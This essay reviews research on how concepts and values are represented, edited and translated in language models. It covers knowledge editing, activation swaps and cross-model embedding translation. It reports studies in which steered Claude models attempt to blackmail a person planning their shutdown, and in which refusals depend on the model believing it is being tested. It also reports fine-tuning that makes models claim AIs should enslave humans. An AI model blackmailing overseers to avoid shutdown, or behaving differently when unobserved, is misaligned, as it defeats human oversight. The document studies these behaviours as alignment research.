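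The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. Adding where each fact appeared to be stored raised this to only 94.8%. The researchers also tried erasing and strengthening facts, using several editing methods. The apparent location never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. ROME worked well at every layer tested except the last. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

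This result undermines the argument that if rewriting one matrix changes a fact, the model must have stored that fact there as a separate item. The edit may instead have added a new item that overrides the old one.

### Facts that should follow from the edit

If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and probably his country change, but his mother stays the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test both the facts that should change after an edit and those that should not. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could recall before the edit.

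Editing the weights gave average accuracies of 38% to 66%, depending on the model, the method and the set of facts. On GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of the logical implications right for randomly chosen facts, but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more related facts to update. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models also do worse on questions that require more steps of reasoning from the new fact.

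The edits also changed facts that should have stayed the same. After ROME edited facts about popular subjects in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model got only 20.6% of the subjects' unrelated properties right, although it had gotten them all right before the edits. ROME's formula replaces the whole vector that the layer retrieves for a subject, and the model probably uses that vector for the subject's other properties too, which may explain the errors. Meng and colleagues' test would have missed these errors because it used facts about other subjects.

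The finding that changing one belief in a language model disturbs others doesn't clearly support holism, because Quine's web of belief connects statements through evidence and inference, and these edits don't reliably follow those connections. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that the best predictor of how an edit to one fact affects another is the similarity between the two facts' gradients. A fact's gradient is the change in the weights that would most quickly make the model more confident of it. If the gradients point the same way, learning one fact strengthens the other, even if the two are unrelated or contradict each other. This dependence is between the facts' vehicles (how the model stores them) rather than their contents.

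Cohen and colleagues got much better results when they left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", before asking the same questions. On randomly chosen facts, LLaMA's average accuracy was 82.5% with the prompt and 48.7% with ROME. So when the new fact was given as text, the model could often work out what followed from it and leave other facts unchanged. ROME seems to have bypassed whatever the model used to do this. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and ROME worked better on the larger ones, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

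### Which changes are correct and which are damage

Suppose an edit makes a model name Inter Miami as Messi's team, but the model still places him in the French league. A defender of separable concepts could count this as a success, because one belief changed and the others stayed the same. A holist would say that the model has only learned to finish a sentence differently and has not acquired the belief that Messi plays for Inter Miami.

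The holist seems right about this case. If a concept's content is its effect on predictions, a state that has lost most of the usual effects no longer has the usual content, like the neuron that predicted the word "John" but nothing else about the evangelist. But the belief about Messi's team needs only a few other beliefs to produce the right prediction about his league, mainly beliefs about which league each team plays in. Its content can depend on those and still be approximately local.

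To distinguish the changes an edit should cause from damage, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, compare editing with belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should take in new information. They use a Bayesian agent as the standard but concede that even this often gives no clear answer. Someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian, depending on their background beliefs, and a model's background beliefs may differ from ours. Nobody could list everything that would follow if the moon turned out to be made of cheese.

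They therefore built an artificial world in which they knew what followed. They took people and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and specified which properties depended on which. A person's occupation, for example, depends on where that person studied. They trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world, and calculated what a Bayesian agent would believe after each edit:

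P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

The sum runs over all the schools the person might have attended. Suppose 80% of people from an architecture school are architects, compared with 5% from a medical school. An agent that is 90% sure someone went to the architecture school, and gives the remaining 10% to the medical school, should be 72.5% sure that this person is an architect. If it becomes 95% sure that the person went to the medical school instead, its confidence that they are an architect should fall to about 9%. The 80% and 5% figures should not change.

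This is the pattern from the garden example, where resetting the sprinkler's timer did not change the other tables. By this standard, an edit spreads correctly if it changes the belief about someone's occupation, but does damage if it changes the belief about how many medical students become architects.

Hase and colleagues then edited the model by fine-tuning a small addition to its weights. For edits that should have changed a dependent fact, the model's agreement with the Bayesian agent was:

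| Fact tested | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, such as a person's school | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact, such as that person's occupation | 97% | 1% |
| Another person's school | 91% | 90% |
| Another person's occupation | 98% | 98% |

The edit changed the intended fact and left beliefs about other people almost intact, but the fact that depended on it almost never changed as it should have. This result counts against the editing method, but it is weaker evidence about beliefs in general, because the model was small and had not learned to use words such as "not" consistently even before the edits. Hase and colleagues add that nothing in a language model's training teaches it to revise its beliefs when someone adjusts its weights, so a few steps of fine-tuning may have little in common with learning a fact.

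A holist can object that the researchers decided which properties depended on which. In the real world an agent has to learn those connections, and any of them might turn out to be wrong. Still, the experiment shows that a belief can have consequences for some things but not others, and that anyone who knows the connections can calculate how far a change should spread.

### Swapping one concept for another

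Changing a model's activations instead of its weights tests more directly what a concept predicts while the rest of the world model stays in place. The most extensive study of this kind is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of its experiments.

The researchers looked for internal states that a model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. They used this average to derive one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Adding the vector for "France" makes the model more disposed to say "France" at some point, though not necessarily as the next word.

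To replace France with China, they measured how much of each vector the activations h contained and exchanged the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two vectors, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps the amounts. Everything else in the activations stays the same. After the same swap, the model answered three different questions about France with China's capital, main language and continent. In another test, the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the sentence.

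The researchers changed one concept, and several predictions changed in the way the new concept required, which is what we should expect if content is approximately local. ROME had to add a new fact to the model, whereas this change only had to make the model use information about China that it already contained.

The swaps didn't always work. The researchers tried them with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The right new answer became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present along its vector, so the vectors rather than the concepts may explain at least some of the failures. On a separate set of questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one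 about the spider, swaps succeeded in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5.

The method also favours concepts with consistent effects, because it averages over many texts. The staircase switch turns the light on as often as it turns it off, so its average effect on words about the light would be zero, even though such a concept could be important to the model. The word vectors accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, so swaps that work as expected are weak evidence about the rest.

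### One concept used in two places

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds in neuroscience that the brain makes a few selected pieces of information available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers found several signs of something similar. Around 25 word vectors were active at a time in the middle layers, and the following MLP layers amplified these vectors up to ten times as much as random directions. When the researchers removed the most active vectors from those layers, the model became much worse at multi-step reasoning but did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions.

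Information can be available to many processes without depending on many concepts, although such availability may sound like Fodor's central cognition, in which any belief can bear on any other. For example, a thermometer reading posted on a noticeboard can influence everyone's plans without any change in the temperature it indicates.

A test with languages poses more of a problem for concept-by-concept translation. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and answered "Bonjour" when asked for that language's word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish.

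So the model must represent the passage's language in at least two ways, one for answering questions about it and one for writing in it. An agent that matched its old concept of Spanish to the word vector would make correct predictions about authors and greetings but wrong ones about the next sentence. The evidence fits the explanation that the researchers changed only one of two representations. This is simpler than the explanation a holist could give, that "Spanish" has no fixed effect and its content varies with the task. If the simpler explanation is right, the agent would need to find both representations, which is more work than finding one but much less than translating the whole model.

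Dictionary features can mislead in a similar way. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel and colleagues describe two features that respond to the word "green" and make words for green more likely. Both were active when the model had to name the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature feeds into later features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When the model had to give the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

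Someone who matched concepts by what activates them would confuse the two. To test whether later connections help tell such features apart, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 when it saw the texts that activated each feature and the words the feature promoted. When it also saw the later features that each one feeds into, its score improved to 0.355.

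The researchers call these results preliminary, and 0.355 is closer to guessing than to a perfect score. But the results suggest that what a feature predicts depends on the features it connects to, as we would expect from Smith's argument about use. The researchers looked only at the features immediately downstream, a small part of the network.

### Values that depend on beliefs

The same post describes tests of several features related to desperation, using a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that someone who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses to use the affair for blackmail. Strengthening one of the features made it attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. The effective feature was connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing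 it.

The workspace researchers used a similar scenario with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but changed a belief instead of an emotion. They removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model then stated that it was being tested in 3% of responses, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 trials to 13.

The model's refusal to blackmail people therefore depended partly on its belief that the situation wasn't real. Anyone who had recorded the refusals as a separate value would have overestimated how reliable they were. But in the other 167 trials the model didn't attempt blackmail even without those vectors, and it often reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation.

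### Narrow training and broad changes

The best-known evidence that values are connected comes from fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model a set of questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. They called this emergent misalignment.

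*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The broad change largely disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

We can interpret this as belief revision about what kind of assistant is writing. Suppose that 1% of assistants are malicious and hide a security hole in half of their programs, while the rest leave one by accident in 1% of theirs. One flawed program should raise the probability of malice from 1% to 34%, and a second should raise it to 96%. If the user asked for flawed code for a course, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the probability stays at 1%. On this account, part of the broad change is correct, because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be harmful in other ways.

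Someone who wanted to alter only the model's coding would still not have asked for this change. Hase and colleagues had raised a related problem for editing facts. A language model learns to imitate many authors, so it can be unclear whose beliefs an edit changes.

Researchers dispute whether fine-tuned models work this way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the broad spread as an open question. It also reports that the measured rate of misalignment can shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

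### A shared component behind the change

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the most direct evidence about what carries the change. The researchers found a small set of directions in a model before any fine-tuning, which they associate with a persona, or character. Harmful training data from four unrelated areas all engaged these directions. They then tested the directions in several ways:

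| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary narrow fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the directions removed from the activations throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the directions removed from the weight updates instead | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, with the directions added to the activations | up to 45.4% |

Adding more of the directions produced more misalignment. Spreading the same amount of harmful data over more areas also made the broad change worse. The belief-revision account would predict this, because bad behaviour in several areas is stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount in one. Changing the weights after training didn't remove the tendency.

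The result supports holism to some extent. Training a model on one kind of harmful behaviour changed its behaviour on topics the training never mentioned, so an agent couldn't safely adjust one value and assume the others would stay the same. But a concept that affects many things can itself depend on only a few. The persona directions look like a common cause, as rain was in the garden, and once the researchers removed them, narrow training no longer changed the model's behaviour so broadly.

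Nobody seems to have measured how much the persona directions' effect varies with the rest of the model's state, but indirect evidence suggests that it varies predictably. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment is uneven across questions, and that the activations a question produces before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the model's answers to it would be afterwards. They also found that training examples and test questions shifted activations in broadly similar directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that such shifts are strong enough to reveal the subject of the narrow training.

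In value translation, the persona has much the same role as the more general concepts in condensation. An agent that cares about secure code may have to translate that value together with whatever its model uses to represent good character. If it matched only the features for code, it could end up with a value that behaved differently after further training.

Changing a model's honesty can test how closely such values are linked. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction taken from the original model. Depending on the steering method, the honesty score rose to 74.6% or 79.4%, well above the original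 score, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 20.8% or 24.2%.

Steering towards honesty partly corrected the model's other misaligned answers. It should have corrected them fully if honesty and the other values were a single quantity, and not at all if they were entirely separate. The honesty direction also still worked after training that changed much of the model's behaviour, so an agent that develops its new model by further training its old one might be able to keep using some of the same directions.

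## Comparing concepts across separately trained models

An agent that trains its new model from scratch can't keep using its old directions, because two separately trained networks can represent the same concept along unrelated directions and may have different numbers of neurons. The agent has to find something else that the old and new models share. Philosophers were already debating in the 1990s what this could be, when they could test their ideas only on networks with a few neurons.

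### Distances instead of axes

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a space of activations, and that two concepts have similar content if they are close together in it. In a space for faces, for example, one axis might stand for the width of the nose. Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness makes sense only within a single space. To call your concept close to mine, we would first have to know that our axes mean the same thing, and Churchland's proposal was supposed to avoid the problem of sameness of meaning.

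In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) suppose that you believe Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and that I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your semantic space then has an axis that mine lacks, and Churchland's proposal doesn't determine how similar our concepts of Nebraska are. An agent that acquires a better world model will usually be in this situation, because the new model makes distinctions that the old one didn't.

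Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered the original objection by comparing the distances between activation patterns instead of their coordinates. Two maps of the same towns, one upside down and on a different scale, give every town different coordinates, but towns that are far apart on one map are far apart on the other. Laakso and Cottrell gave two networks the same inputs, calculated the distance between each pair of activation patterns within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. Rotating or rescaling either space doesn't affect the result, and the networks can have different numbers of neurons.

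They tried this on small networks trained to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways. Three encodings gave measurements of the light from each sample as decimals, binary digits, or bumps of activity over five units (the Gaussian encoding). The fourth, the sequential encoding, gave only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. A second experiment used two of the encodings and varied the number of hidden units.

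| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different random starts | above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and Gaussian encodings | above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Decimal and sequential encodings, second experiment | about 0.3 |

The figure of 0.8 for different senses is less impressive because those senses were already alike. Distances between the decimal inputs correlated at nearly 1 with distances between the Gaussian inputs, and at about 0.6 with distances between the binary inputs. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and networks trained on it matched the others less well. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training probably explains the figure of 0.3. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which is enough to teach a network to put two reds closer together than a red and a blue.

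The agreement between networks of different sizes is better evidence. The distances in these networks correlated at 0.93 with one another but only 0.23 with the distances between the decimal inputs, so the networks hadn't simply copied the arrangement of their inputs.

Churchland called this work "a decisive answer" to the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied that it compares the states of brains and leaves out their contents. For example, a pattern in a group of neurons may make an animal flee. If those neurons were put into a larger brain, the same pattern may do something else, or nothing, depending on what the neurons are connected to.

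They are right that similar distances don't guarantee similar effects. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a related problem in neuroscience, where researchers often compare brains with networks by comparing distances. They show that mistaken conclusions about mechanism could explain contradictory findings there. An agent could use similar distances to identify concepts that might correspond, then alter the new concept to see whether the predictions change as they did when it altered the old one.

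### Adding text to a word model

If a change in one meaning changed all the others, as strict holism implies, an agent could never find a stable counterpart for anything. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) examines how much changes in word models, which are holistic by construction. The simplest kind counts how often each word occurs near every other word. These counts are the word's coordinates, so its position depends entirely on its relations to the rest of the vocabulary.

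Grindrod and colleagues distinguish two kinds of instability in such a model. Absolute instability is change in a word's coordinates, and differential instability is change in its relative distances from other words. Rotating the whole space changes the coordinates but preserves the distances. They argue that only differential instability could cause problems for communication, and the same seems true of translation.

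Their first model used *The Making of Americans*, a novel of about 522,000 words by Gertrude Stein. They then added a short story by Ernest Hemingway with fewer than 1,500 words. Every similarity score they list for "know" changed slightly, but its nine nearest neighbours and their order stayed the same. For "glass", all nine changed. The old list included "chandeliers" and "prisms", and the new one included "saucer", "waiter" and "table", because Hemingway's story is set in a café.

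The difference comes from how often the model had already seen each word. Hemingway's story supplied 3 of the 1,408 uses of "know" in the combined text (0.2%), but 5 of the 7 uses of "glass". New text does little to move a word that a model has already seen often and in consistent contexts.

The same pattern appeared in a larger model trained on 143 million words of Wikipedia, to which 21 million words from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy were then added. The ten nearest neighbours of "can" stayed the same, except that the last two swapped places. "Atomism" occurred 9 times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the encyclopedia, and its list of neighbours changed noticeably, although seven of the ten are on both lists.

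This answers the charge that holism makes every meaning change at once. A word's position can depend on every other word, but not equally on each. The holist is right that, strictly speaking, a change in one place moves every word, but the effect can be large nearby and negligible elsewhere.

However, the evidence consists of a few example words, which suggest that rare words are the least stable. If so, the risk of mistranslation would be higher for an agent that valued something its training data seldom mentioned.

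### Matching concepts without shared examples

Laakso and Cottrell knew which point in one network matched which point in the other, because the same colour sample had produced both. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, showed that translation sometimes works without this information. Their algorithm receives two tables of distances, such as one for "cat", "dog", "lion", "shark" and "tortoise" and another for their German equivalents in an unknown order. It starts with every pairing about equally strong. A pairing gets stronger if its two concepts have similar distances to other concepts, especially to those that already seem to correspond. Each pairing also weakens any rival pairing that shares one of its concepts.

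In simulations, they placed concepts at random on a plane and made a second system by copying the positions with a little noise. At a noise level of 0.3%, the algorithm matched every concept correctly less than half the time with three concepts, 74% of the time with five and 92% with fifteen. A larger system allows more incorrect matches, but it also gives each concept a more distinctive set of relations. The holist's objection might lead us to expect the opposite result, because it makes a large web of connections look like an obstacle to translation.

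The method is sensitive to noise, though. Doubling the noise to 0.6% cut the success rate for fifteen concepts from 92% to 17%. The algorithm also tended to match either all the concepts or none, so an agent couldn't count on a noisy match being mostly right.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors between real embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They were mainly concerned with security, because someone who stole a database of vectors from an unknown model could translate them into the space of a familiar model and learn about the original documents.

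Their method, vec2vec, trains networks that carry each model's vectors into a shared space and back out into either model's space. It never receives the same text from both models. Training combines several requirements:

- Translated vectors should be hard to tell apart from the target model's real ones. A separate network learns to spot the difference, and the translator learns to defeat it.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
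- Texts should be as similar to one another after translation as they were before.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million short passages, one for each model. To test it, they looked for the nearest match to each translated vector among 8,192 real vectors from the target model. For models built on different base networks, the nearest match was the right text 82% to 100% of the time. Some of the models had the same base network, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation, so those pairs are a weak test of the translator. The training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. An agent would have to recognise the best result without knowing the right answers.

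For comparison, they gave several standard matching methods the correct 8,192 vectors in shuffled order. When the base networks differed, the best of these methods, which aligns two sets of points by the distances within each set, almost never found the right text. Distances alone were therefore not enough here, although they had worked in Goldstone and Rogosky's tiny and nearly identical systems.

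### Whether large models converge

Jha and colleagues had reason to expect a shared space because of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as networks grow, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If it is correct, an agent that replaced one large model with another could expect its old concepts to be arranged in much the same way in the new model.

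Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence came from how researchers measured similarity. One common measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the overall arrangement of points and runs from 0 to 1. With 1,000 inputs, two sets of independent random vectors, which should score 0, score about 0.09 if they have 100 dimensions and 0.5 if they have 1,000. Wider models therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

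To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that its vector for a dog might be compared with the other model's vector for a bus. They repeated this many times, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. Inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in the other, but the distances between them did not match. For example, wolves might be among the nearest neighbours of dogs in both models, but closer to dogs in one than in the other. Shared neighbours would be enough to identify a concept, but perhaps not to preserve a value that depends on degrees.

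Researchers still disagree about whether separately trained models converge globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend toward global convergence.

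Shi and colleagues also discuss a finding that agreement on neighbours collapses when the test includes many more inputs. They attribute this at least partly to the test keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test depends on much finer distinctions.

Even if models converge, they may not be converging on reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that networks with random weights were more similar to one another than trained networks were. Much of the similarity must therefore come from their common architecture. The paper attributes the rest to shared statistics in the models' training data. It also found that models were most alike on hard problems where their reasoning failed, and in the layers before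 the models reached an answer.

The data also have a common source. People wrote the text and took the photographs, mostly of things at a human scale, and chose what was worth recording. Models trained on this material could agree because they learned from the same people. A model trained only on particle collisions might learn quite different concepts.

The reason two models trained on human data agree matters little for an agent moving between them, but it would matter more for de Blanc's agent, whose new quantum model may contain no everyday concepts.

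*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions whether similar activations establish similar content. Larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and properties of the world, so some of the measured agreement could be accidental. The paper suggests looking at what tasks a model uses its representations for, which is close to Fodor and Lepore's point about the fleeing animal.

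### Translating concepts whose content is relational

All these methods identify a concept by its relations to many others. A holist can accept every successful result, because none shows that a concept has content of its own. But the holist's conclusion that concept-by-concept translation has nothing to pair doesn't follow. On Churchland's view, the position for red in one of Laakso and Cottrell's networks gets its content partly from its distances to the other colours, yet we can still find the corresponding position in another network. A concept whose content comes only from its relations still has content, and an agent can compare those relations.

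The agent does have to match many concepts at once, and in that respect vec2vec is more like de Blanc's map between whole models than a search for one concept's counterpart. But de Blanc's map needs an entry for every pair of states, while vec2vec learns from a sample and can then translate vectors one at a time. A natural latent needs only two suitable observables, but many concepts don't have them.

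Relations between concepts can also fail to single out one translation. If five concepts are all equally far apart, there are 120 ways to pair them with five others that have the same spacing, and the distances fit every pairing perfectly. Identifying the right pairing then requires information beyond the relations, such as a label or an observation that both systems share.

Goldstone and Rogosky found that giving their algorithm one correct pair of concepts at the start also helped it match the others. With fifteen concepts and 0.6% noise, it matched 31% of concepts correctly without this hint. If the hint had helped only that pair, accuracy would have risen to at most 35.6%, but it rose much more. An agent might therefore match a few concepts with fairly local content, such as temperature, by what they predict, and then use them to locate concepts such as well-being that depend more on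 the rest of the model.

### Errors behind a good average

Fodor and Lepore had another objection to Churchland, which is more serious for values. They argued that similar content isn't good enough for making choices, since a landscape with a tiger in it may be quite similar to one without.

The results for vec2vec show how badly an average can mislead. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. These are the results for translating from GTR to E5, two embedding models with different base networks:

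| Texts and method | Average cosine similarity | Right text ranked first | Average rank of right text among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers, vec2vec | 0.83 | 84% | 3 |
| Questions and answers, standard matching | 0.83 | 0% | 3,888 |
| Medical records, vec2vec | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |

Standard matching gave an average rank only a little better than the 4,096 or so expected from random guessing, yet its cosine similarity was as high as vec2vec's. E5's vectors apparently all point in roughly the same direction, so even the wrong text gets a similarity of about 0.83. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, vec2vec's average similarity hardly changed, but almost all its matches became wrong. Results were better for other pairs of models, and vec2vec correctly matched 60% of the records translated from Granite to GTR. An agent that watched only the average similarity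 would not have known whether most of its matches were wrong.

A translation can also have a genuinely high score and still reverse a value. Suppose that whether a patient consented to treatment accounts for 1% of the squared length of a record's vector. A translation that swapped "consented" and "refused" but got everything else right would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. It would probably find the right record too, unless the collection contained another that differed only in consent.

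Laakso and Cottrell's measure has the same weakness. Their 627 colour samples give 196,251 distances, and swapping one red sample with one blue one affects only 1,250 of them. If two networks differed only in this way, the correlation between their distances would still be about 0.99.

A word's nearest neighbours are also an unreliable guide to its meaning. In the Wikipedia model of Grindrod and colleagues, the second-closest word to "can" was "must", with a similarity of 0.89. The two words occur in similar contexts, but a rule that people can leave is very different from a rule that they must leave.

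An agent could look for such errors by translating pairs of situations that are alike except in something it values, such as two medical records that differ only in whether the patient consented. The translation should preserve the difference and its direction. The agent can use its old utility function to help choose the pairs, since the most revealing ones have nearly identical descriptions but very different utilities.
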